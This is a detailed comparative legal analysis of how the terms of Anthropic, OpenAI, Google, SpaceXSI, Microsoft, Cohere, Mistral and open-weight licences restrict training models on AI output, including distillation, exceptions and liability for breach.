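Anthropic's policy also forbids using Claude to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A developer who had Claude write a script to harvest answers from another lab's model, in breach of that lab's terms, would probably violate Anthropic's policy as well.

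### Permission and exceptions

In its help article on training with outputs, Anthropic says customers may not use its services to train or develop AI models without written permission, but then allows them to train models that don't compete with its own. The article's examples are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic permits sentiment analysis tools but prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models". A developer who builds a sentiment classifier from Claude's outputs typically has Claude label each review as happy or angry, then trains the classifier to predict those labels, which makes them training targets.

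Anthropic probably means to allow narrow tools but stop people from training general-purpose models to imitate Claude's answers. That would explain why the article permits summarization tools but prohibits general-purpose chatbots. But a business customer can't safely rely on the article, because it isn't part of the contract. Consumers have a slightly better case for relying on it, because their terms require them to follow any guidelines Anthropic posts on its services. If the article counts as one of those guidelines, Anthropic could hardly enforce the article's prohibitions without also allowing the uses it permits.

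The approval exception in D.4 is also ambiguous. The words "except as expressly approved by Anthropic" come directly after the ban on reselling, so someone could read them as applying only to resellers. That reading is unlikely, because in Anthropic's commercial terms of May 2024, which didn't mention reselling, the exception came directly after "competing AI models". Anthropic probably didn't intend to remove its power to approve training when it added the resale ban. The terms do not describe how to apply for approval or on what grounds Anthropic would grant it.

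The exception for fine-tuning is in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which override the commercial terms if the two conflict. Anthropic "may offer" a service that lets customers train a model further on their own data, and using it doesn't violate "the prohibition on training in the Agreement". The training must be solely for the customer's use of that service. A bank could use answers written by Claude to customise a model through Anthropic, if Anthropic offers it the service. The exception would not cover using the same answers to train an open-weight model on the bank's own computers.

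The phrase "prohibition on training", without the word "competing", suggests that Anthropic reads its contract as barring more than competing models. Otherwise, a bank customising a model for its own clerks would hardly need an exception. Lawyers sometimes add exceptions out of caution, but this one makes most sense alongside the usage policy, which covers training any model on Claude's output.

### Changes since 2024

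The commercial ban goes back at least to Anthropic's terms of January 2024. Anthropic (2024) used the same wording in its March terms for customers who used Claude through Vertex, Google's cloud platform. The only substantive change to the clause came between May 2024 and June 2025, when Anthropic added the resale ban to D.4. Anthropic has copied the current version into its terms for schools.

The consumer clause changed just as little. Anthropic's European consumer terms of May 13, 2024 already had the phrase about "any" models, and by September 2025 the company had added the resale ban there too. Anthropic has revised the clause without resolving the ambiguity, which is now more than two years old.

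The surrounding terms changed more. In 2024, a business had to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own users followed the acceptable use policy (now called the usage policy). The current commercial terms drop that phrase and allow the customer and its users to use the services only in compliance with the terms. A company whose users harvest Claude's answers through its product can no longer cite the "reasonable efforts" wording in its defence.

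In its European consumer terms of May 2024, Anthropic promised not to train its models on non-public material, except for feedback and conversations flagged for safety review. By September 2025, Anthropic could train on European consumers' conversations unless they opted out. The restriction on what those consumers could train with Claude did not change.

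## What OpenAI's terms forbid

OpenAI's ban is narrower than Anthropic's because it covers competing models but not other competing products, and it restricts what customers do with the output rather than what they use the service for. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, apply to ChatGPT and other services for individuals, while the OpenAI Services Agreement applies to the API and the business versions of ChatGPT. The Services Agreement therefore covers even a hobbyist with an API key, in Europe as well as in America, and includes exceptions that a ChatGPT subscriber doesn't get.

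### The consumer rule

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users from using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI." Its *Europe Terms of Use* and its *Education terms* for teachers contain the same ban. ConductAtlas found the American text unchanged on October 21, 2026.

OpenAI's terms clearly allow a student to use ChatGPT for help with a model that predicts bicycle rentals, because the model doesn't compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's consumer clause leaves the same use of Claude in doubt. But OpenAI doesn't define "compete" either, and it now does business in many fields. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include rules for a financial version of ChatGPT, a healthcare version and a website builder. A start-up that trains a model on ChatGPT's answers to explain people's credit scores could now be a competitor, since OpenAI offers credit score services.

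The list also forbids users to "Automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", whatever the purpose. Saving ten thousand ChatGPT recipes for a cookbook breaks this rule if a script does it, but not if a person copies them by hand. Stanford's Alpaca data has 52,000 answers, which would take about 870 hours to copy by hand at one a minute. The extraction rule is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to distilling ChatGPT through the app than the ban on competing models. It is also easier to enforce, because OpenAI can look for automated traffic without knowing what the user plans to train.

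### The business rule

Section 3.3(e) of OpenAI's Services Agreement, in the May 2025 text, forbids business customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". Customers also must not permit their end users to do so, including people who use a customer's app that runs on OpenAI's API.

OpenAI still used this wording in 2026. A version for US government customers, approved on April 30, has the same ban and exception. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the general agreement has an effective date of January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) records that OpenAI changed five sentences on June 13, but shows the changes only to subscribers. ConductAtlas still found the same effective date in October, so customers can't use it to determine whether 3.3(e) has changed. Some customers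 may also be on older wording, because most updates don't apply to order forms they signed before OpenAI notified them.

### The Permitted Exception

The definition, near the end of the agreement, has two parts. Under the first, customers may use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute the models or make them commercially available to third parties. OpenAI gives classifiers and embeddings as examples. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers. Similar texts get similar numbers, which makes the model useful for search. An insurer could have a GPT model label 100,000 letters by topic, then train a small, cheap classifier on those labels to sort the rest of its letters.

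The insurer's classifier hardly competes with OpenAI, so it might not need an exception, but other classifiers do compete. For example, OpenAI has a moderation API for detecting abusive content. An online forum that trained its own abuse filter on GPT's labels would be replacing that API. The exception allows this as long as the forum keeps the filter to itself.

The exception also suggests that OpenAI interprets "compete" broadly, since a ban that covered only rivals to ChatGPT would have little need to exempt classifiers. That is a risk for anyone who wants to sell one. The ban doesn't stop developers from selling a classifier that doesn't compete, but if they are wrong about whether it competes, the exception doesn't protect them, because it doesn't cover classifiers that are sold.

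A classifier given away for free still counts as "distributed", and so does one whose parameters are published. The terms are less clear about a company that keeps the classifier on its own servers and sells the results. An email provider can reasonably say that it hasn't made its spam filter available, because customers receive only the sorted mail. Selling API access to the filter would be much harder to defend.

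A private classifier can also help build a chatbot. Suppose a rival lab has GPT rate a sample of web pages, trains a classifier on the ratings, and uses it to choose text for pretraining a chatbot. The exception covers the classifier but not the chatbot, and OpenAI could argue that the lab indirectly used GPT's output to develop the chatbot.

The second part of the exception lets customers use output to "fine tune or customize" models that OpenAI offers through its paid services. A company can therefore distil a large OpenAI model into a smaller one if OpenAI provides both. It may train an open-weight model on the large model's output only if the result doesn't compete with OpenAI or is a private classifier.

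Anthropic's commercial terms also allow training that Anthropic expressly approves. OpenAI's clause has no such exception, but a customer large enough to negotiate could get permission written into its order form, which overrides the rest of the agreement.

### Other restrictions on training

Section 3.3(f) lets business customers extract data only in ways the services permit. This restricts them much less than the consumer rule does, because an API is designed to return output to software.

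Section 3.3(d) bans reverse engineering, which OpenAI defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". Researchers often use "model extraction" for copying a model's behaviour by sending it many prompts, which could describe large-scale distillation. If the term has that meaning here, the ban would apply even to a student model that doesn't compete, and the Permitted Exception wouldn't help. But the definition ends with a general reference to discovering the services' source code or "underlying components", so OpenAI more likely means attempts to recover the model itself, such as its parameters.

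OpenAI's November 2026 service terms override both main contracts where they conflict. They don't ban competing models, but they limit ChatGPT's voice audio to non-commercial use and don't give users OpenAI's rights in it. A company that trained a commercial speech model on recordings of ChatGPT's voice would probably be in breach even if OpenAI sold nothing similar.

### Rival products and training code

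A start-up can use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to write a coding assistant that competes with Codex but runs on another company's model. The start-up hasn't developed a model, so 3.3(e) doesn't apply. Anthropic's commercial terms would forbid using Claude to write the same assistant.

Code for training models is a harder case. Suppose an engineer at a rival lab has Codex write the program that trains the lab's next chatbot, and the training data consists entirely of text licensed from publishers. This isn't distillation, because none of OpenAI's output is in the training data.

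But the program is itself output. OpenAI's definition covers anything the service returns in response to a customer's input, and the service terms refer to "Output generated by code generation features". The chatbot competes with ChatGPT, so the case depends on whether running the program counts as using it "to develop" the chatbot, which it does in ordinary English. OpenAI also wrote "develop" rather than "train", and developing a model includes writing the software that trains it.

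The lab could reply that OpenAI meant to ban copying. The clause sits between a ban on reverse engineering and a ban on extracting data, and people usually build classifiers and fine-tune models by using output as training data. The lab could add that, on the broad reading, applying a one-line bug fix from ChatGPT would break the contract.

Code that trains a competing model probably counts as output used to develop it. These points about context are fair, but they don't change the clause's wording. The exception isn't limited to training data, since a customer could equally have Codex write the code for a private classifier. Covering even small bug fixes makes the ban harsh on rival labs, but not absurd. The same reasoning applies to a lab that has GPT grade its chatbot's answers and uses the grades to decide which version to keep.

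Advice is a less clear case. If the engineer reads ChatGPT's explanation of a stalled training run and then writes the fix, the lab has arguably used output, though none of it ends up in the program. If the engineer ignores the answer, the lab hasn't used any output, so it hasn't broken 3.3(e). Under Anthropic's service restriction, just asking the question could be a breach.

In such a dispute, the lab could argue that any ambiguity in "develop" should be read against OpenAI as the drafter, because the May 2025 agreement has no clause saying that neither side counts as the drafter. An Anthropic customer would not have this advantage.

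### Other people's answers and old answers

The developer Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the ban applies only to the user who generated the data, not to anyone who later receives it. That is plainly the better view when the recipient has never accepted OpenAI's terms.

The wording supports Hartford even when the recipient has an OpenAI account. The Services Agreement defines "Output" as output based on input from the customer or its end users, and OpenAI adds that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. A customer who downloads a stranger's file of GPT answers and trains a chatbot on it could therefore argue that it used no "Output" as the contract defines the term. The argument would be much weaker if the customer had asked the stranger to make the file.

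OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lists the sections that continue after the contract ends, and section 3, which contains the ban, isn't among them. A company could close its account, keep the answers it owns, and argue that it is now free to train a competing model on them.

OpenAI would have a good reply if the company had planned the competing model all along, because collecting the answers for that purpose was arguably already a use of output to develop a model, and the agreement preserves claims that arose before it ended. This reply is weaker against a company that thought of the project a year after leaving.

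### Changes since 2023

In March 2023, when Stanford released Alpaca, OpenAI (2023) had a single contract for ChatGPT and the API. It banned building competing models, with no exceptions, and automated extraction except through the API. By August, businesses had a separate contract, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), which allowed customers to develop private classifiers and fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

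| Date | Contract | Competing with | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | Terms for ChatGPT and the API | OpenAI | None |
| August 28, 2023 | Business terms | OpenAI's products and services | Private classifiers; fine-tuning OpenAI's models |
| May 31, 2025 | Services Agreement | OpenAI's products and services | The same, plus customising models through OpenAI's other paid services |
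| January 1, 2026 | Consumer terms | OpenAI | None |

OpenAI replaced its business terms with the Services Agreement on May 31, 2025, as announced in *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on its developer forum. OpenAI moved the exceptions out of the ban and into the definitions, but hardly changed them. The consumer rule has the same wording now as it did in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024).

Some smaller changes favour customers. The March 2023 ban applied to "output from the Services". Because "output" lacked the capital letter that marks a defined term, the ban could more easily have covered answers generated for somebody else. After introducing the ban, OpenAI also added the list of sections that continue after the contract ends. In November 2023, its *Business terms* (2023) still kept in force any provision "intended by their nature to survive", which could well have included the ban.

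In March 2023, OpenAI assigned its rights in the output to users "Subject to your compliance with these Terms", a condition that Anthropic still applies to consumers. OpenAI had dropped the condition for businesses by November 2023, and its current consumer terms don't have it either. If a customer trained a competing model, OpenAI would therefore have to rely on the customer's promise not to do so, as Anthropic would with a business.

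### What a breach could cost

Section 14.1 of the May 2025 agreement rules out claims for indirect damages, including lost profits, but makes an exception for customers who breach section 3.3. OpenAI can therefore claim the profits it lost to a model that a customer built in breach of the ban. The November 2023 terms had an equivalent exception.

Section 14.2 separately caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event that gave rise to the claim. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but it has no exception for breaches of section 3.3.

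Suppose a start-up paid OpenAI $40,000 over the year and trained a competing model that cost OpenAI $2 million in profits. For an ordinary breach, the exception for 3.3 would let OpenAI recover up to $40,000 of those profits, when it could otherwise recover none. If the start-up committed wilful misconduct, neither the bar on lost profits nor the $40,000 cap would apply, and OpenAI could claim the full $2 million.

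Wilful misconduct lifts the ban on indirect damages by itself, so the exception for 3.3 matters only when the customer's conduct was less serious, and then only up to the cap. Large-scale distillation is rarely accidental, so a dispute over it would probably depend on whether knowingly breaking the contract amounts to wilful misconduct, a term the agreement doesn't define.

The terms give individuals less protection. The American consumer terms limit OpenAI's liability to a user, but not the user's liability to OpenAI. A ChatGPT subscriber is more likely to lose the account than to owe OpenAI money. OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke the terms. In Europe, it must make that decision "acting reasonably and objectively".

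Claims for damages under the Services Agreement generally go to arbitration, but OpenAI may ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". Such an order could cut off a customer who was still collecting output. It is less clear that the phrase covers a customer who has finished training and is selling the model, because the agreement defines output separately from the services.

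## What Google's terms forbid

Google offers its Gemini models under three main contracts, each with a different ban. The first covers developers who use the Gemini API or Google AI Studio, a website for trying out prompts. The second covers companies that use Gemini through Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software. The third is Google's general terms, which cover the Gemini app as well as Google Search and Maps.

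| | Gemini API and AI Studio | Google Cloud | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | March 23, 2026 | July 16, 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
| What Google restricts | The service | The service and the output | The output |
| Forbidden purpose | Competing models | Similar or competing products; similar models; replacing a Google model | Any machine learning model or "related AI technology" |
| Exceptions | None | Google's own tuning tools; some work without Google's closed models | None |
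| Who must comply | The developer | The customer, who must also restrain its end users | Anyone who uses Google's services |

The API contract is the most permissive for people who don't want to build a rival to Gemini. The Cloud contract is stricter, even though Google wrote it for businesses.

### The Gemini API and AI Studio

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers from using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services". This is a service restriction, like the one in Anthropic's commercial terms, but it covers only models, so a start-up may use Gemini to write a coding assistant that runs on another company's model.

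Google's definition of "the Services" includes the Gemini API, AI Studio and any other developer service that refers to these terms. An older version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* named only the first two. The current wording of the ban dates back at least to the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect on May 14 of that year.

Google doesn't define "compete", so it's unclear whether the ban covers a company that trains a general assistant on Gemini's answers and uses it only internally. Google loses some business, but the company isn't offering the assistant to anyone, and in ordinary usage that isn't competing. The Cloud terms give this reading some support because they separately ban replacing Google's models, which would be unnecessary if "competing" already covered it. But different lawyers may have written the two contracts, so the difference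 in wording may not be deliberate.

Unlike OpenAI's business terms, Google's API terms have no exception for private classifiers. They also have none for training that Google approves or for Google's own tuning feature, which the terms mention elsewhere. Tuning hardly needs an exception, since a model that runs only inside Google's service doesn't compete with it.

Developers who share generated content are also responsible for how the recipients use it. A developer who posts 50,000 Gemini answers online could therefore face a complaint from Google if a rival lab trains on them, although the terms don't make clear whether the lab's training would put the developer in breach.

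A stricter rule applies when Gemini bases its answers on Google Search results, which Google calls grounding. Developers may not "train on, or otherwise learn from" these answers, even for a non-competing model, and the rule still applies after the contract ends. Google Cloud's terms include the same rule. Developers collecting training data under either set of terms should turn grounding off first.

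### Competing products on Google Cloud

The ban for Cloud customers is in section 17 of the July 16 version of Google's *Service Specific Terms* (2026). According to Google's summary of changes, a July 29 revision dealt only with a new product and a Canadian regulation, so section 17 probably stayed the same.

Section 17(a) forbids customers from using an AI service or its output "to develop a similar or competing product or service". The ban therefore covers the start-up's coding assistant, which the API terms allow.

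The word "similar" extends the ban to products that don't compete. Read literally, it would prohibit many of the uses Google sells the service for. Google advertises its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, as a place to build AI agents, and it also sells an app that provides agents for employees. If a bank uses the platform to build an agent for its own staff, that agent is similar to Google's app. Google surely doesn't mean to forbid this, but the terms don't explain where the limit is. A customer who guesses wrong has little protection, because Google may suspend its access immediately over "any suspected violation".

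Section 17(a)'s one exception is for customers who use the Agent Platform without Google's pre-trained models, which Google defines as models it has trained but not released openly. A rival lab can therefore use the platform's training tools to build a chatbot from the lab's own data. The lab could also use Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, or Anthropic's Claude on the platform without breaking 17(a), but it would have to follow those models' separate terms.

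### Replacing a Google model

Section 17(b) applies only to output. Customers may not use output to "substitute, replace, or circumvent the use of a Google Model", directly or indirectly, or to "create or improve models similar to a Google Model".

Suppose a furniture shop pays for Gemini on Google Cloud to sort its emails by topic. After a year, it trains a small classifier on the 20,000 emails Gemini has labelled and stops paying for Gemini. The shop doesn't compete with any AI company, but it has broken 17(b) because it used Gemini's output to replace Gemini. OpenAI's exception for private classifiers would allow the same project with a GPT model.

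"Google Model" includes every closed model that Google has trained, not only Gemini, and Google Cloud also sells speech recognition, translation and image analysis. A hospital that trained its own speech recogniser on transcripts from Google's service would probably be creating a similar model, even if only its doctors used it.

The exception to 17(b) covers Google's own tools. If a service offers fine-tuning or distillation, customers may use its output to make what Google calls a Modified Google Model, and use that in place of the original. The furniture shop could distil a large Gemini model into a smaller one, if Google offers distillation for those models. The shop would still pay Google, though perhaps less for each email.

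The shop would also have less control over the modified model. Google gives the customer sole access to it but owns the intellectual property in it. Where a service lets customers export the model, they receive it as licensed software and must delete every copy when the agreement ends, so a shop that left Google Cloud would have to build a new one.

This exception doesn't override 17(a), so a start-up that tunes Gemini into a rival chatbot still breaches the terms. The exception also doesn't appear to cover Gemma, because a Modified Google Model must be based on a closed model. A Cloud customer who trains Gemma on Gemini's answers may therefore be breaking the terms, even though Google made both models.

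Google changed the name from "Fine-Tuned Google Model" on May 29, 2026 and revised the definition. The new definition mentions distillation. A section for resellers still defines the old term, and that definition mentions retraining and fine-tuning but not distillation. Google probably made the change to clarify that its exception covers distillation.

Section 17(b) refers to output from an AI service without specifying whose model produced it. Read literally, it would stop a lab from using its own model on the Agent Platform to write training data for a chatbot like Gemini. That would defeat much of the purpose of the exception in 17(a), so Google more likely means its own models' output.

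Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also restrict the use of models that Google is still testing. Customers may not disclose the output to a third party without written permission. Google exempts a list of models on the Agent Platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. For other preview models, publishing a file of answers without permission breaks the contract, even if nobody trains on the file.

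### The Gemini app

Google's general terms, which took effect on July 30, forbid users from developing "machine learning models or related AI technology" with content that Google's AI has generated, which Google (2026) lists as an example of abusing its services. The British English version has the same rule. Google wrote in *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026) that it revises these terms every couple of years, so the wording is probably still current in December.

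The rule doesn't mention competition. A student who copies code from the Gemini app into her model for predicting bicycle rentals is using AI-generated content to develop a machine learning model. OpenAI would allow this with ChatGPT, but Google's wording prohibits it, even if Google is unlikely to object.

The student would have a weak argument if she replied that the list only illustrates a ban on abusing, harming or disrupting Google's services, and that her homework does none of these. Google allows jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) within its own testing programmes, and reverse engineering where the law permits it. It makes no similar exception for training models, which suggests that it treats all such training as abuse.

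The terms don't define "related AI technology." It could include a benchmark that a researcher assembles from Gemini's answers, or the coding assistant that the start-up may build through the API.

The ban is in Google's general terms, so it applies to anyone who uses a service such as Search, whether or not they sign in. It also covers answers that Gemini wrote for other people. Someone who uses Search but has never opened the Gemini app could therefore be in breach if they train a model on a stranger's file of Gemini's answers. OpenAI's business terms, by contrast, define output as responses to input from the customer or its end users.

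Google's rule used to restrict use of the service itself. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service*, last modified on March 14, 2023, barred people from using its generative AI services "to develop machine learning models or related technology". The student could have broken that rule just by asking how to choose a model, even if she ignored the answer. Google kept the sentence in a later version with different age rules. The 2026 general terms don't name these additional terms, so it is unclear whether Google still applies them to the app.

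Google's general terms also cover some businesses. In a November version that Google has since replaced, its *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* (2025) put Gemini Business under the general terms, while the Cloud terms covered Gemini Enterprise. A Gemini Enterprise customer can still come under both contracts within a single account, because Google applies its general terms to optional products such as Flow and Whisk.

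People using the app have better protection against losing access than Cloud customers do. Google may suspend app users for material or repeated breaches, and it promises them advance notice and a chance to respond when reasonably possible.

### Extracting or replicating the model

All three contracts separately restrict attempts to get at the model itself, even by people who don't plan to compete.

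The API terms are the broadest. Developers may not try to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services", and Google counts its models and the data behind them as components. In May 2024, the equivalent sentence banned only extracting or replicating the models. Because the sentence now includes data, it probably also bans attempts to get Gemini to output its training data, which the Cloud terms give as an example of forbidden extraction.

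"Replicate" could also cover distillation. A university group that trained a student model to imitate Gemini as closely as possible might not compete with Google, but it would be trying to replicate Gemini in the ordinary sense of the word. The group could answer that Google's only example is "parameter weights", and its student's weights differ from Gemini's. But Google's wording covers "any component", so the example doesn't rule out other kinds of replication, and imitating Gemini closely is risky. A classifier that sorts furniture emails replicates almost nothing of Gemini and should be safe.

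Section 17(c) of the Cloud terms bans reverse engineering and extraction but doesn't mention replication, which 17(b) largely covers. Google's general terms ban reverse engineering only when the aim is to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms generally ban collecting answers automatically, while Google's general terms ban automated access only when it ignores the machine-readable instructions on Google's web pages.

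### The same answer under three rules

If the furniture shop had labelled its emails through the Gemini API, it could have trained its classifier freely, because the classifier doesn't compete with the API. On Google Cloud, it would have had to use Google's tuning tools. It couldn't have trained a classifier at all on answers from the Gemini app, even if the labels were identical to those from the other two services.

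A saved answer doesn't show which contract it came under, so a company whose staff access Gemini by more than one route has to record where each answer came from or follow the strictest rule for the whole collection. Any danger posed by a copy of Gemini doesn't depend on how its maker obtained the answers, so the rules probably differ because they were drafted separately, not because of a considered policy.

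Paying for the API adds to the confusion because Google bills API customers through Google Cloud and uses the payment sections of the Cloud contract. The API terms don't include section 17 of that contract, and they state that they don't govern direct use of Google Cloud services. An API customer who doesn't use those services directly has to follow only the API ban.

Google's general terms might also apply to API output, since almost every developer also uses Google Search, which those terms cover. Google's specific terms prevail in a conflict, but the two bans don't strictly conflict, because a developer could obey both by training no models at all. The general ban probably doesn't apply, because Google would have had no reason to limit the API ban to competing models if another contract already prohibited training any model. Google also lists the contracts that API users must accept, and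 the general terms aren't among them.

A business can therefore choose the API before it starts a project. The student with the bicycle data may not be able to, because Google limits the API and AI Studio to adults working "for professional or business purposes".

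## Other providers' terms and open-weight licences

The rules vary even more among the smaller providers of hosted models than among the three largest labs. Elon Musk's xAI forbids businesses to train any AI system on its models' output without permission, while the French company Mistral lets customers train a rival chatbot.

| Provider and customers | Date of terms | What the provider restricts | Forbidden purpose | Exceptions |
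|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXSI, all users | August 14, 2026 | The service and the output | Competing products and models, possibly all machine learning models | None |
| SpaceXSI, businesses | October 27, 2026 | The output | Training any AI system | Permission in an order form |
| Microsoft, businesses | – | The service | Generating training data for AI that works like Microsoft's | Some models in Microsoft Foundry |
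| Cohere, through cloud marketplaces | July 23, 2025 | The service and the output | Similar or competing products and models | Chatbots and other apps that run on Cohere's models |
| Mistral, consumers in Europe | April 7, 2026 | Image output | Competing image generators | None |

### SpaceXSI, formerly xAI

SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), Elon Musk's company formerly called xAI, makes the Grok models. Its acceptable use policy forbids consumers and businesses from using its service or output to develop "machine learning models or any products or services that compete with SpaceXSI" (SpaceXSI, 2026). It also forbids helping someone else do so.

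It is unclear whether the ban covers all machine learning models or only those "that compete". An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* prohibited developing "models or services that compete with xAI", which more naturally meant competing models only. The new wording puts "any" before "products", which makes it easier to read the models as a separate item. On that reading, a student couldn't use Grok for help with homework on a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The context favours the student, because SpaceXSI lists the ban as an example of "Detrimentally impacting the Service", which her homework doesn't do. But the same list bans distilling outputs, with no mention of competition, so she would have a weaker case if she trained her model on Grok's answers.

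SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) are clearer for business customers, who may not use output to train "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" unless an order form permits it. An insurer that wants to train a private classifier on Grok's labels therefore has to negotiate permission, whereas OpenAI's business terms would allow the same project with a GPT model. SpaceXSI also requires businesses to hold their own users to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do.

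SpaceXSI's rules on damages are almost the reverse of OpenAI's. OpenAI can claim lost profits from a customer who breaks its ban, but only up to a year's fees for an ordinary breach. SpaceXSI removes its cap of a year's fees when a customer breaks the acceptable use policy, but it can claim lost profits only if the customer committed fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If a start-up's competing model cost SpaceXSI $2 million in profits, SpaceXSI could recover none of that for an ordinary breach, though it could claim its direct losses in full.

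### Microsoft

Microsoft's product terms for businesses forbid customers from generating output "for the express purpose of creating synthetic training data" for AI with "substantially similar functionality to a Microsoft AI service". Customers also may not help others do so.

Microsoft's ban depends on what the customer intended when it generated the output. Suppose a furniture shop uses a Microsoft model to sort its emails for a year and then decides to train a classifier on the labels. It hasn't broken the rule, because it didn't generate the labels to create training data. If it had planned the classifier from the start, it would have a problem if the classifier did much the same job as one of Microsoft's services. On Google Cloud, the shop would be in breach if it replaced Gemini with a classifier trained on Gemini's labels, whether or not it had planned to.

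Microsoft's ban can apply to any model similar to Microsoft's own products, even if the developer never sells it. A hospital that used a Microsoft model to generate thousands of fake dictations, then trained a speech recogniser on them for its own doctors, would risk breaking the ban because Microsoft sells speech recognition. The ban covers only training data, so an engineer at a rival lab could use a Microsoft model to write the program that trains the lab's chatbot.

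Microsoft's acceptable use policy might still prohibit some of this work under a different rule, which bans using its online services "to replicate product functionality". That could cover a start-up that uses Microsoft's AI to write a close imitation of a Microsoft product, even if the start-up trains no model.

Microsoft does allow customers to feed output into "dynamic AI models or systems". The phrase probably means software that passes one model's answer to another while carrying out a task, as many AI agents do. Microsoft also refers to an exception in its terms for Azure Direct Models, a group of models on its Foundry platform. The terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription apply until the next renewal. A Microsoft subscriber planning a long project is therefore less exposed to changes than an Anthropic customer, whose terms can change on 30 days' notice.

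Some of Microsoft's other services have stricter rules. The *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* ban using the output to train any AI model, and Google has a similar ban for answers based on its search results. A version of Microsoft's consumer agreement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Microsoft changes services agreement to add restrictions for AI offerings*, barred using Microsoft's AI services, or data from them, to improve "any other AI service".

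### Cohere and Mistral

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Cohere's terms for customers who buy its models through a cloud marketplace. These customers may not use the service or its output to build a similar or competing product, or even for "understanding how to build" one. An engineer planning a rival model could therefore be in breach just by asking a Cohere model how companies train such models. Cohere also bans benchmarking, so a researcher would need permission to publish a ranking that includes its models.

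Cohere is clearer than Anthropic about ordinary customers' products. In the terms that AWS reproduces, Cohere states that using its models to power a chatbot or another function of a customer's app doesn't count as competing, as long as the customer isn't trying to get around the ban. Anthropic gives no such assurance to a start-up selling a coding assistant that runs on Claude. But Cohere lists its restrictions among the sections that continue after the contract ends, so a company that closes its account and then trains a competing model on the old answers is still in breach. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement didn't include its ban among the sections that continue.

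Mistral restricts very little. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026) prohibit using "image Outputs" to develop or train an image generator that competes with Mistral's products, but only as far as the law permits. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) and the May 2026 version of its commercial terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Output Restrictions*, contain the same rule. Mistral has revised the commercial terms twice since then, but the rule on images probably still applies, because the changes described in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* concern customer data, liability and how Mistral updates the contract.

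None of these clauses restricts training on text. A developer may use Mistral's written answers to train a competing chatbot, provided they are extracted only by methods Mistral's products allow. Mistral limits consumers to personal use of its API, so a business would need the commercial terms. It also bans using third-party material from web searches for machine learning, so a developer collecting training data should turn web search off.

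Mistral may have copied the image rule from a supplier. When it added image generation to its Le Chat app in 2024, it used a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, which restricts training on the images its models generate. That would explain why Mistral protects images but not text, the main output of its own models.

### Buying a model through a cloud platform

Many businesses buy AI models from a cloud provider they already use, such as Amazon or Google. The buyer may then deal with both the company that made the model and the company that runs it.

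A business that buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, is still bound by Anthropic's ban. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic is the seller, and customers agree to a version of Anthropic's commercial terms dated August 18, 2025. Section D.4 of those terms bans building competing products and models, just as the terms for direct customers do. The Bedrock terms also incorporate Anthropic's usage policy, which more broadly bans training AI models without authorization.

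Anthropic's terms also apply on Google Cloud. They are the main restriction on a lab that uses only Claude there, because Google exempts such customers from its own ban on competing products. Anthropic also requires customers to follow the cloud provider's policies, so buying through a cloud platform can add restrictions but doesn't remove Anthropic's.

Anthropic says the technology it supplies to Bedrock and Google Cloud doesn't give it access to customers' prompts or Claude's answers, except for what it calls Covered Models. It may keep and review those models' prompts and answers for safety, even if it has promised a customer not to retain data. Anthropic would find it harder to detect a customer distilling any other Claude model through a cloud platform.

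AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemma on Bedrock. Customers accept each model's open-weight licence as well as Amazon's service terms. They don't need an account with DeepSeek or Alibaba, so those companies' API terms don't apply.

Microsoft sells several other companies' models on Foundry, but some of them keep the right to enforce their own rules. Microsoft applies xAI's acceptable use policy to Grok and names xAI as a beneficiary that can enforce it. A customer who trains a competing model on Grok's answers could therefore face a claim from SpaceXSI, despite having a contract only with Microsoft. Black Forest Labs has the same right. Its terms ban developing competing products, and give training or distilling "any other AI models" with its output as an example. As with Anthropic's consumer clause, it's unclear whether this covers models that don't compete.

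Mistral's models are slightly more restricted on Foundry because Microsoft's terms for them ban "model extraction or stealing attacks", which Mistral's consumer terms don't mention by name. OpenAI uses the same phrase, and in both cases it more likely refers to stealing the model itself than to distillation.

### Llama and Gemma

Developers who download an open-weight model and run it themselves must follow its licence, but not the terms of the maker's API. Licences usually apply to a particular release, so two models from the same company can have different rules.

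| Model | Training another model on its output |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Forbidden if it improves another large language model |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Allowed; a model released to others must have a name starting with "Llama" |
| Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 | Allowed, but an imitation of Gemma comes under Gemma's terms |
| Grok 2 | Forbidden for general-purpose models, except permitted versions of xAI's own |
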